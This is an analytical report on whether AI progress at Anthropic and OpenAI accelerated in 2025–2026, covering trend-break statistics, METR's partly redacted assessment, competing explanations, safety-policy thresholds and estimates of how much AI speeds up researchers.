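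#### Uneven releases and hidden jumps

Real releases are also irregular. On Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models, the gaps range from 16 days to 104. The error in a slope depends on how widely the releases are spread. Four releases within two months give an error of 20 points a year, compared with 6.7 for four spaced evenly over six months. Two releases at the start of the six months and two at the end reduce the error to 5.0, but leave no data on what happened in between.

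That gap could hide a one-time jump in scores, which is the easiest thing to mistake for a change in slope. Analysts often force the old and new trend lines to meet at the break. This appears to make the estimate more precise, cutting the six-month error from 6.7 to 4.0 and the twelve-month error from 2.8 to 1.6. But if scores actually jumped, the fitted line can reach the higher scores only with a steeper slope.

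If progress continued at 15 points a year after a single jump of 5.8 points, the size of Mythos Preview's lead, the joined line would show an average slope of 30 points a year after six months, 23 after twelve and 19 after 24. At twelve months, the false increase in slope is five times its calculated standard error, so it would appear highly significant in a test even though the underlying rate of progress had not changed.

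Letting the new line start at its own height removes this error, provided the jump came before the first release in the new segment, but it brings the larger errors of the worked case. The same choice arises with the data METR published from Anthropic. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) found that a jump with a smaller change of slope also fit those points well.

### Which remedies help

Epoch AI's April comparison predicted later models from earlier ones, which guards against curves that only fit noise in past data. Anthropic used a related check on Mythos Preview. It recalculated its index as of each past release, using only the data available then, to find out whether every new model looks like a break from the trend when it first appears. This kind of check can expose a method that raises false alarms, but it can't show whether the newest gain will last, because testing that requires later models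 that don't exist yet.

Fixing the break date in advance removes the need for the sup-F test's higher threshold. For example, a developer could name the day its staff start using a new model and count only scores from later models. An error of a few months in the date does little harm compared with the false alarms from searching over all possible dates. If the doubling actually came four months after the chosen date, a twelve-month estimate would average 26 points a year instead of 30. Fixing the date only works if the developer records it before the scores come in.

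Averaging several measures reduces error most when their errors are independent. Averaging four independent indices would halve the six-month error, from 6.7 to 3.4, but it would fall only to 5.3 if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. Errors in AI indices are likely to be correlated because the indices often test the same models on overlapping tasks, and because part of the scatter is real variation between models, which affects every index. A measure based on different evidence, such as the compute needed to reach a fixed score, would probably help more than another collection of coding tests.

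More frequent measurements help too, but less than waiting does. Testing a checkpoint (a saved version of a model in training) every month instead of every two months lowers the six-month error from 6.7 to 5.7. Matching the precision of a full year within six months would take about 35 checkpoints, or more than one a week. Even that estimate is optimistic, because it assumes independent errors and checkpoints from the same training run share many of their errors. Checkpoints, which only the developer has, are more useful for dating a change. If scores rise sharply between two checkpoints a week apart and then resume their old pace, the gain was a jump. Public releases two months apart could fit either a jump or a faster pace.

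## An inspection inside one developer: METR at Anthropic, 2026

In 2026 Anthropic gave METR access to some of its internal records, including scores for unreleased models. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and published their assessment on 5 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI's help with the research.

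The team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI), quotes METR's fuller list, which includes measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds up its staff, and forecasts for a future model. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. METR therefore depended on what Anthropic supplied. Its study was also observational, comparing records and accounts from different dates. Such comparisons can show fairly well whether progress sped up, but they are much weaker evidence of why.

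METR is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic, but it accepted free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. One team member had discussed a job at Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged a more general pressure not to criticise a company's redactions, because it could lose future access by doing so.

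### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the text, but METR kept the right to disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. At the top of its assessment, METR wrote that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said the aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

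A table in the assessment lists what METR saw but could not describe. According to Bot Mutiny, the list covers key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. These are the data an outsider would most want for working out why progress sped up. Readers can examine the rise in benchmark scores themselves, but they must rely largely on METR's judgement for the explanation, and METR conceded that this reliance is greater than would be ideal.

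Mowshowitz infers that METR published only the part of its argument it could show, and that the full case is stronger. That may be true, but METR also wrote that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to interpret the redacted evidence, so that evidence is unlikely to contain a single decisive fact.

Anthropic's interests are mixed. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome fast progress. Its chief executive had also called for a slowdown on 12 September, in the middle of the assessment, partly because AI was doing more of the work of building AI. But a finding that progress had doubled would bring the company to a threshold in its own safety policy. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion about it. Mowshowitz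 supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena the company, which would let someone besides METR see the full evidence.

### About twice the earlier pace

METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's own index, the AECI. Since October 2025, scores have risen by about 29 points a year, 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. That implies an earlier rate of about 15 points a year.

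| Estimate | Ratio to the earlier rate | Progress in 12 months, at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| AECI, central estimate | 1.9 | 23 months |
| AECI, 95% interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | 18 to 34 months |
| AECI, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 | 13 to 35 months |
| With all developers' models | 1.4 | 17 months |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 | 24 months |
| Values that would not surprise METR | 1.3 or 3 | 16 or 36 months |

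The 95% interval describes the uncertainty that remains after an analyst has chosen a method. Other reasonable methods gave ratios as low as 1.1, which would be hardly any acceleration, so the choice of method matters at least as much as the scatter of the scores. METR's overall judgement also draws on the redacted evidence. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment shared that judgement.

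The ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. If the second explanation is right, rivals' inflated scores could have hidden part of a real acceleration. Anthropic may also have only been catching up with the leaders, a possibility also raised in the debate over Mythos Preview.

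The ratio also depends on the rate used as the baseline. METR lists an unusually slow earlier period among the reasons the true acceleration could be smaller. If Anthropic's normal pace was 18 points a year and its progress was slower than normal before October 2025, a rate of 29 is only 1.6 times normal. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, meaning its best models score close to the maximum on many of them. The newest scores then depend on the few tests that are still hard, and the recent slope depends heavily on those scores.

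This acceleration, like most of the earlier acceleration that Epoch AI found, concerns well-specified tasks. METR is uncertain how its figures relate to broader abilities.

### How unreleased models change the picture

METR's chart adds several unreleased models to the public ones. Mowshowitz argues that it rules out a one-time jump at Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026 followed by a return to the old slope, because the newest internal scores are too high. He considers that a valid reading of the public data alone, though he never found it convincing. Including the unreleased models raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7, the figure in Anthropic's system card for a model in its small Haiku tier, to about 1.9.

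Most of the apparent acceleration was therefore already visible in the earlier estimate. The internal models are more useful for determining the shape of the acceleration, because they add data from the months after Mythos, when a jump would look different from a lasting trend break.

However, they are not fully independent observations. The LessWrong user dprkay, who had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart in several ways, noticed that two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. dprkay thinks each pair is two versions of one pretrained model. If so, an unusually good pretraining run would raise both scores, and the second score adds little information about the trend. At 29 points a year, the difference within each pair equals about three weeks of progress.

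Inconsistent dating can also make a chart steeper. Staff may use a model for months before the public can, so a chart would steepen if it dated older models by release and the newest by internal use. At the old rate of 15 points a year, a two-month head start adds about 2.5 points. Adding that to one year's gain would produce an apparent ratio of roughly 1.2 with no change in the underlying pace. That error would be noticeable but far too small to account for the ratio of 1.9.

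### Attributing the acceleration to AI

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. This is a share of the extra progress, so if the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 2, AI would be responsible for 0.8 of the increase, and without it Anthropic's pace would be 1.2. If AI accounted for half of the increase, the pace without it would be 1.5.

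METR also thinks that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration when it began in late 2025. Its 80% figure applies to a year later. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted version, interprets the assessment the same way. On her reading, a mix of causes may have started the faster pace, but automation is probably the large majority of the reason it has continued. METR's grounds for this view are redacted, and EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) emphasised that METR had cited no decisive evidence for it.

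METR is much more confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This removes the simplest rival explanation, but several others remain. Anthropic could have divided the same compute differently between pretraining and reinforcement learning, or its researchers could have had a run of good ideas.

Anthropic could also have hired more researchers. By dprkay's count, the assessment quotes eleven Anthropic researchers, who evidently disagreed about the cause. Two of them brought up hiring; one ranked it first among the causes, and the other placed it in the top two. A third, identified only as L, had a "favored interpretation" based on a non-AI factor that is redacted in the published text, so outsiders cannot evaluate it.

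Based on the interviews, METR also reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, though researchers described "signs of life" that suggested such contributions might come soon. METR is therefore claiming that people with AI tools were making progress faster. Some employees put their own speed-up at about twelvefold, but such self-reports have often been unreliable.

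### Did reinforcement learning arrive late at Anthropic?

The most developed alternative comes from the LessWrong user nostalgebraist, who responded to METR in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). It begins with the acceleration of 2024, when the slope of the best ECI scores roughly doubled around the time reasoning models appeared. Separating the scores by company shows that the acceleration was at OpenAI. Its models dominated the top of the index for a while, so the industry's trend was almost the same as OpenAI's. Claude models showed no such change in 2024.

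Anthropic's break came in late 2025 and is visible in the public index, without any internal data. The scores are sparse, but the break looks much like OpenAI's, in that the slope suddenly doubles and the line is fairly straight on either side. Each company has sped up once, by about a factor of two. Anthropic was improving slightly faster than OpenAI before their respective breaks, so it is also slightly faster after them, and it has now caught up. Nobody attributed OpenAI's doubling to coding agents, which were too weak to help much in 2024. nostalgebraist therefore asks why Anthropic's doubling shouldn't have the same cause as OpenAI's, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, adopted a year or so later.

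This explanation fits the drop in METR's ratio from 1.9 to 1.4 when other developers' models are included, because most of the industry's acceleration had already happened. It also fits METR's belief that something other than AI contributed in late 2025. It is consistent with METR's finding about training compute too, since a company can devote more of its compute to reinforcement learning while its total compute grows at the usual rate.

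The timing fits the parallel with OpenAI less well. OpenAI's acceleration coincided with its first reasoning models, but Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before the start of METR's faster period. For the parallel to hold, Anthropic must have used reinforcement learning on a modest scale at first and expanded it greatly later in the year. That is quite possible, and METR could have checked because it saw Anthropic's compute figures for each kind of training, but the published text does not settle the question.

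It is harder to say how long the faster pace should last. Suppose a developer raises the share of its training compute that goes to reinforcement learning from 5% to 50% in a year. Its spending on reinforcement learning grows tenfold, on top of the growth in total compute. The following year, the share can at most double. dprkay thinks the share is already very high and may be impossible to double again. If the gain came from this shift, Anthropic's pace should soon fall back unless something else sustains it. METR thinks AI's help is now doing so.

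OpenAI's record complicates this reply. The leading reasoning models, many of them OpenAI's, stayed close to one straight line on the public index from September 2024 to the summer of 2026. Either reinforcement learning can support a faster pace for nearly two years, or its effect faded at OpenAI and another source of progress took over without a visible bend in the line. Anthropic's faster pace has persisted for one year, which is consistent with both possibilities and so gives little reason to prefer METR's explanation to nostalgebraist's.

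Tom Davidson, who published a framework for takeoff speed in 2023, accepts that reinforcement learning contributed but doubts that this is reassuring. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) argues that anyone who accepts the faster pace has to revise some belief upwards. If AI supplied the extra research labour, it is a better researcher than he had thought. If progress sped up without a matching increase in research effort, then a given amount of effort produces more progress than he had thought, which would also strengthen any later feedback loop. This second inference is vulnerable because a new method may make progress easier only until researchers have exploited it.

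### A jump followed by a smaller change of slope

dprkay's alternative concerns the shape of the acceleration more than its cause. It starts from a substantial jump at Mythos, which is hard to avoid given how much better Mythos Preview was than Opus 4.7, released just over a week later. METR's assessment argues against a jump with no later change in slope. But a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits the points quite well, in a version that leaves out the mid-sized Sonnet models.

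If staff used Mythos to speed up their research, the benefit would take time to appear in the scores, because people have to learn to use a new model well and training its successor takes months. When dprkay moved the change of slope to ten weeks after the early version of Mythos, the ratio rose slightly, to 1.69. dprkay also points out that if the slope steepens immediately at Mythos, the delayed effect of an older model, Opus 4.5, is a better explanation than Mythos itself.

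The two accounts give nearly the same total gain for the year. If the old rate is 15.3 points a year, METR's line gains 29 points between October 2025 and October 2026. In a simplified version of dprkay's account, scores rise at the old rate for five months, jump at the end of February, and then rise at about 25 points a year. Without the jump, the gain is 21 points, so a jump of 8 points would make the totals equal. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the old trend when Anthropic announced it in April. If the company's staff had it by the end of February, as the dates on METR's chart suggest, it was about 7 points above the trend then, close to the 8 required.

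Earlier AECI figures mildly favour the jump over a faster pace. If Anthropic's pace had doubled in October 2025, Opus 4.6 should have been 4 to 5 points above the old trend when it came out in early February. But the line Anthropic fitted to eight models ending with Opus 4.6 rose by only 13.6 points a year, slightly less than METR's older rate of about 15. One high score among eight would steepen the line only modestly, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the evidence for a faster pace comes mainly from Mythos and the models after it.

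When dprkay left out Mythos and fitted only the Opus models and two earlier Sonnets, the recent slope was 34.8 points a year, steeper than the 27 to 29 of the Mythos models. If both trends continued, the lines would soon cross. dprkay suspects that Opus was catching up because Anthropic could train it on the larger model's outputs, a technique called distillation. This can't be the full explanation, because Opus 5.5 ended up close to the Mythos line, and a smaller model trained only to imitate a larger one would normally stay further behind.

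dprkay's own conclusion is that Anthropic was moving at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and had reached about twice the old pace only recently. A series of straight lines, each steeper than the last, would amount to compounding acceleration. The data are far too thin to establish that, and dprkay grants that the pattern could be noise that happens to match what people expected to see.

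Both of dprkay's ratios lie inside METR's 95% interval, so the disagreement is smaller than it first appears. From now on, METR's line and the refit differ by only about 4 points a year. If a developer releases a model every two months, with a scatter of 2.5 points, it would take roughly 18 months of new models for that difference to exceed two standard errors. The distinction matters for takeoff mainly because Anthropic can't count on repeating a jump that came from making a model larger.

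### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The obvious way to test these explanations is to look at OpenAI, which had its reinforcement-learning gain in 2024 and now has coding agents nearly as good as Anthropic's. If AI's help with research has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, OpenAI should show a similar effect as a second acceleration. If Anthropic was only catching up, OpenAI should still be on the trend it has followed since 2024.

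Public scores up to the summer of 2026 favoured the single line. On 24 November, METR published an analysis of the perplexity figures that OpenAI had released two days earlier. It found a possible second acceleration, with pretraining loss starting to improve faster around March 2026. Pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so the explanation that nostalgebraist proposes for Anthropic can't account for a break in it.

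But the change in pretraining also has rival explanations. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that it coincides with a model called Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research producing results all at once. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up its pretraining during those two years. Fixing the problem would have let its researchers apply their backlog of ideas and use much more compute, so progress would look extremely fast for several months. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but considers it the default explanation, which METR should have included and tried to rule out. If gw is right, loss should return to a slower trend after one or two more models. It would be difficult for a backlog to explain a fast pace that lasted through 2027.

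Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, reads OpenAI's figures on its researchers as evidence against METR. Researchers' token use had risen by about 900% since July and code per contributor had risen about eightfold, yet the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. If progress comes from experiments, OpenAI was gaining very little from the extra AI work. However, the number of experiments depends on how many chips are available, and AI could also help by choosing better experiments or finding errors before a run starts. The levelling off therefore suggests that compute may be limiting the gains, but it doesn't show that there were none.

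Anthropic's internal records could help test both explanations further. If the AECI slope rose in step with the share of compute spent on reinforcement learning, and rose before staff had strong agents, that would strongly support nostalgebraist's explanation. METR's explanation would gain support if progress also sped up in pretraining, and if it sped up most in the teams that relied most on AI. Anthropic could publish this comparison as ratios after a one-year delay, which would reveal much less to competitors than the raw figures would.

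A deliberate interruption would be even more convincing. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using each new frontier model for capabilities research is a small natural experiment, but at 29 points a year, the AECI rises only about 1.1 points in 14 days. Even if the wait halved the pace of progress, it would reduce the gain by about half a point, well below the scatter between models. A 90-day wait with the same effect would reduce the gain by 3.6 points, which could be detectable over several models but probably not after one.

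### The threshold in Anthropic's safety policy

These disputes affect whether Anthropic counts as having reached the threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities. The threshold requires the rate of progress to have doubled, with automated research as a plausible cause.

The condition on cause is easily met, since METR's guess of 80% is far more than "plausibly" requires. The condition on the rate is a close call, because an AECI ratio of 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) gives roughly even odds that the true ratio is at least 2. Expected progress may also have put Anthropic over the threshold, because the version of the policy in effect since July 2026, as Cotra summarises it, counts progress the company expects as well as progress it has observed.

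METR had been checking Anthropic's statements on this subject since the spring. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found the evidence inadequate. It criticised a staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

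Much of Anthropic's case was not public even then. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes a report that relied substantially on internal tests of research ability, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and the staff survey. METR recommended that Anthropic improve the survey and report other indicators that would give earlier warning.

Anthropic published its next risk report in August. By then Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that the company merged into its production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but it was noticeably less confident because its best task-based tests had become too easy to rule much out, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In the public report, Anthropic acknowledged that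 AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two.

Anthropic was less definite in the confidential version that METR read. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but considered it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The uncertainty is too large to distinguish 1.97 from 2, yet the public version stated that Anthropic had not reached the threshold.

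Alongside its main assessment, METR published a review of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic moved closer to this position in November, when it told prospective investors that it might soon meet the threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic had already met it, based on METR's estimate that progress has doubled since October 2025.

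A different baseline could still reverse that verdict. METR compares the past year with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If reinforcement learning produced the faster pace of late 2025 with little help from AI, that pace is arguably the right baseline. Anthropic would then have to double its speed again, to nearly four times the old rate, to meet the threshold. Whether it has already met the threshold therefore depends less on the difference between 1.9 and 2 than on when AI began to contribute substantially, and most of the evidence about that is in the redacted part of METR's assessment.

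## How much AI speeds up the people who build it

If AI caused most of the acceleration at Anthropic, it must have made the company's researchers much faster. **Uplift** is the factor by which AI multiplies the speed of a person's work, so a researcher with an uplift of 2 does two days' work in one. Estimates for staff at the leading developers in 2026 range from less than 2 to about 12, and much of the variation comes from differences in method.

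### Randomised trials

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers on 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but afterward they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

Without random assignment, developers would have used AI on the tasks that suited it, and a comparison would have mixed the effect of the tool with the effect of task choice. The slowdown result is now out of date because the tools were from early 2025. The developers' misjudgement of their own speed matters more today because many later estimates rely on self-reports.

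METR then ran a follow-up with newer models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggested that AI now sped developers up materially, but that the method had become unreliable. Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* quotes METR's reasons. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably changed who signed up. Some who joined withheld the tasks they expected AI to speed up.

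Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI makes no difference to five of them and cuts the other five to 40 minutes each. All ten then take 13 hours 20 minutes instead of 20 hours, an uplift of 1.5. If the developer withholds four of the tasks that AI speeds up from a trial, the remaining six take 10 hours 40 minutes instead of 12 hours. The measured uplift is then 1.125, a gain of 12.5% instead of 50%. Timing tasks also fails when a developer runs three agents at once, because the same hour can go toward several tasks.

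In February 2026, METR proposed shorter, more intensive experiments with better pay, as well as questionnaires and data on how developers already use AI (METR, 2026). One of its researchers had just tried using such data, collecting 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from seven METR technical staff (METR, 2026). The study compared the time each person spent on a task with a language model's estimate of how long an experienced engineer would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound and believes the true ones are substantially lower. The transcripts cover only work that people chose to give an agent, some of which they would never have done by hand.

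### Asking the staff

Surveys are much cheaper to run, and the uplift that Anthropic staff report in them has risen quickly. In late 2025, heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3, according to the LessWrong user wunan, who relayed the figures with some doubt. The figure for Mythos Preview in April 2026 was about 4. By the autumn, staff were reporting about 12.

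These answers may be honest but misleading, because people tend to think about speed when asked about value. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of two days, even though the project hardly needed one. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents put the gain in the value of their work at a median of 1.4 to 2 times, and the gain in speed at about 3 times.

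A rough check is possible, because a large uplift should show up in the pace of progress. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt modelled software progress as proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

where compute means the chips that run experiments. If compute stays fixed, an uplift of *u* multiplies software progress by *u*^0.55. Suppose also that software supplies two thirds of the growth in effective compute and that the other third continues as before.

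| Uplift | Software progress | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 2.5 | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |
| 4 | 2.1 times | 1.8 times |
| 5 | 2.4 times | 1.9 times |
| 12 | 3.9 times | 2.9 times |

METR's central estimate was that the pace at Anthropic had about doubled, which corresponds to an uplift of a little over 5 if AI caused all of the increase. Greenblatt also guessed about 5, and he reads the model of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, as requiring about 8. An uplift of 12 would have nearly tripled the pace. METR would not be surprised by a tripling, so the staff's answers aren't impossible, but they are probably too high by a factor of two or more.

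Greenblatt thinks Anthropic made the opposite mistake in April. It estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the fourfold uplift it observed, but Greenblatt thinks that researchers working 40 times as fast would far more than double the pace. If he is right, Anthropic either badly underestimated what its survey result implied or did not really believe the result.

The table holds compute fixed, but a company whose researchers became much faster would have good reason to increase it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic would have scaled up its experiments in proportion to the uplift. The exponents in Greenblatt's formula add up to one, so if labour and compute both grow 2.5-fold, software progress does too, and an uplift of 2.5 is enough to double the overall pace. Labour then accounts for 55% of the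 gain. METR credits AI with 80% of the acceleration, and 55% of that is 44%, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that the share is below half. Anthropic might not have bought the extra compute without AI, so AI arguably deserves some credit for compute's contribution too. Tadepalli is mainly interested in the policy implication that rules restricting research compute would slow progress more if compute caused much of the acceleration.

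OpenAI asked its staff what they would give up to keep their agents, a question whose answers may be harder to inflate. In a survey of 101 people reported by The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the median respondent would trade 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If six people with agents are worth ten without them, the agents multiply the team's labour by about 1.7. The median respondent would also give up 30% of the team's compute, which corresponds to an uplift of only 1.3 in Greenblatt's formula. Both trades were hypothetical. If respondents were comparing frontier agents with last year's agents rather than with no agents, the full uplift is larger.

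### Counting merged code

Companies keep exact records of the code that staff merge into shared projects. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its contributors merged 2.5 times as much code per day in the last quarter of 2025 as in 2021–2024, 5.8 times as much in the first quarter of 2026, and eight times as much in the second.

Nobody thinks that eight times as much code means eight times as much research. Redwood Research guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of a company's code, engineers might be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. But Thomas Kwa, who led METR's original study of time horizons, argues that under standard economic assumptions, eight times as much code implies an uplift above 2 from coding agents alone (Kwa, 2026). This is Kwa's own opinion, and some colleagues at METR disagree.

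The simplest version treats research as the product of two inputs:

research output = code^*a* × other work^(1 − *a*)

Here *a* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at a half and assumes, conservatively, that AI doesn't help with anything else. Eight times as much code then yields 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as much research.

Code might be a poor substitute for thinking, though, or a fairly good one. Kwa therefore adds an elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which is low when the two kinds of work need each other like a left and a right shoe, and high when one can replace the other. If AI makes an hour of coding *s* times as productive and researchers divide their time in the best way, uplift *U* and the multiple of code *M* are

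*U* = [*a* *s*^(*σ*−1) + 1 − *a*]^(1/(*σ*−1))

*M* = *s*^*σ* × *U*^(1−*σ*)

With *M* = 8 and *a* = 0.5, these equations fix the other quantities for any given *σ*. (At *σ* = 1 they reduce to the simple version.)

| Elasticity *σ* | Speed-up per hour of coding | Time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 |

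The uplift hardly changes with *σ*, which measures how easily code substitutes for other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers would write eight times as much only if writing it had become extremely fast, which would leave them a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, a smaller speed-up is enough, because they shift their time into coding. The estimates agree so closely partly by luck, because the result is least sensitive to *σ* when *M*, the multiple by which code output grows, is near *e*², or 7.4.

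The uplift estimate is much more sensitive to *a*, the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. If that share had been 30%, the simple version would give 8^0.3, or 1.9. At 70% it would give 4.3. The uplift is at least 2 only if coding took at least a third of their time. Most people Kwa asked thought a half was reasonable, but better evidence is needed for this number.

Kwa also assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, but AI may write more lines to do the same work. In METR's 2025 trial, the ten developers who had both tasks that allowed AI and tasks that didn't added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use it. Dividing the eightfold increase in lines by a middle value of 1.83 gives 4.4, which lowers the uplift to 2.1. Kwa replies that verbosity can't explain most of the recent rise, because AI was already writing most of the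 code when the multiple was 2.5. This doesn't rule out an increase in useless code, which may well have grown fastest once agents became good.

Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's at METR, suggested that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and around half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times, for an uplift of 1.6. The model allows for each extra line being worth less than the last, but it assumes that people stop coding when their time would be better spent elsewhere. They may not stop, because coding with agents is fun and companies that publish code counts give staff a reason to raise them. Someone who doubts that code can replace much thinking could instead conclude from the eightfold rise that researchers are writing far too much code.

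AI probably also helps less with critical code than with routine code. If it makes routine code eight times as fast to write and the code for a major training run only twice as fast, most of the new lines will be routine. Kwa included this difference in a version of the model and still thought an uplift above 2 was likely, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. Anthropic's average also covers everyone who merged code in the past year, including people who build products, so many new product features would raise it without speeding up research.

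Anthropic could settle part of this with little effort by taking samples of its old and new code and having a model delete every line that isn't needed for the code to work. The share of code left in each sample would measure verbosity directly, and reviewers could then judge how much of the remaining code anyone used.

Counts of agent use have the same weakness as counts of code and are one step further from results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work in mid-August. By October the average was 5.7 per researcher. Median use was worth $2,400 a day at list prices, up 62% in a month, though some of the increase came from switching to more expensive models. The September report also found that researchers were posting less in one of the main channels where they ask other teams for technical help, and that one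 team had stopped holding its office hours. These changes may be more informative than the usage counts. Agents seem to have taken over a good deal of the troubleshooting that used to hold up experiments.

### How much of the work Claude leads

Anthropic has also tried to measure automation task by task. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish three sets of figures, on AI's share of research, the oversight of agents and the use of compute. The paper estimates that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

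"Led" is a level on a scale by Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude leads a task if it completes most of the work from a broad instruction while a person supervises. For example, it might find the fault in a broken data pipeline, repair and test it, and then ask an engineer whether to deploy the fix. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but was not fully autonomous on any of it.

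The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the rating in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate copy of Claude then assigned the level, and Anthropic weighted the results by human working time.

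A second copy of Claude guards against careless errors but not against errors that both copies share. If Claude tends to mistake a tidy transcript for a finished job, both copies will do so, and only human checks on a sample would reveal it. The steep rise since February may also exaggerate the change, because so much of the work was already at the level of collaboration that a modest improvement could move many categories from collaboration to Claude leading within a few months. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027. It assumes that the remaining categories are no harder to move than the first quarter of them.

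The 26% doesn't translate directly into uplift, which depends mostly on how much AI speeds up the work that Claude doesn't lead. If the tasks Claude leads took no human time at all and AI gave no help with the rest, researchers would have 74% of their old work left, for an uplift of 1/0.74, or 1.35. If AI also doubled their speed on the rest, the uplift would be 2.7.

### Tests of research skill

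Much of that remaining work is deciding what to try. In the autumn, OpenAI's interviewees still criticised agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They said people came up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but that Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would remain better at coming up with ideas.

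*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an early experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025) in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. By contrast, METR found in November that models designed no useful new tests of AI ability. The difference may be due to feedback, since a benchmark soon shows which of two ideas was better, but a researcher choosing a direction for the next year has no such check.

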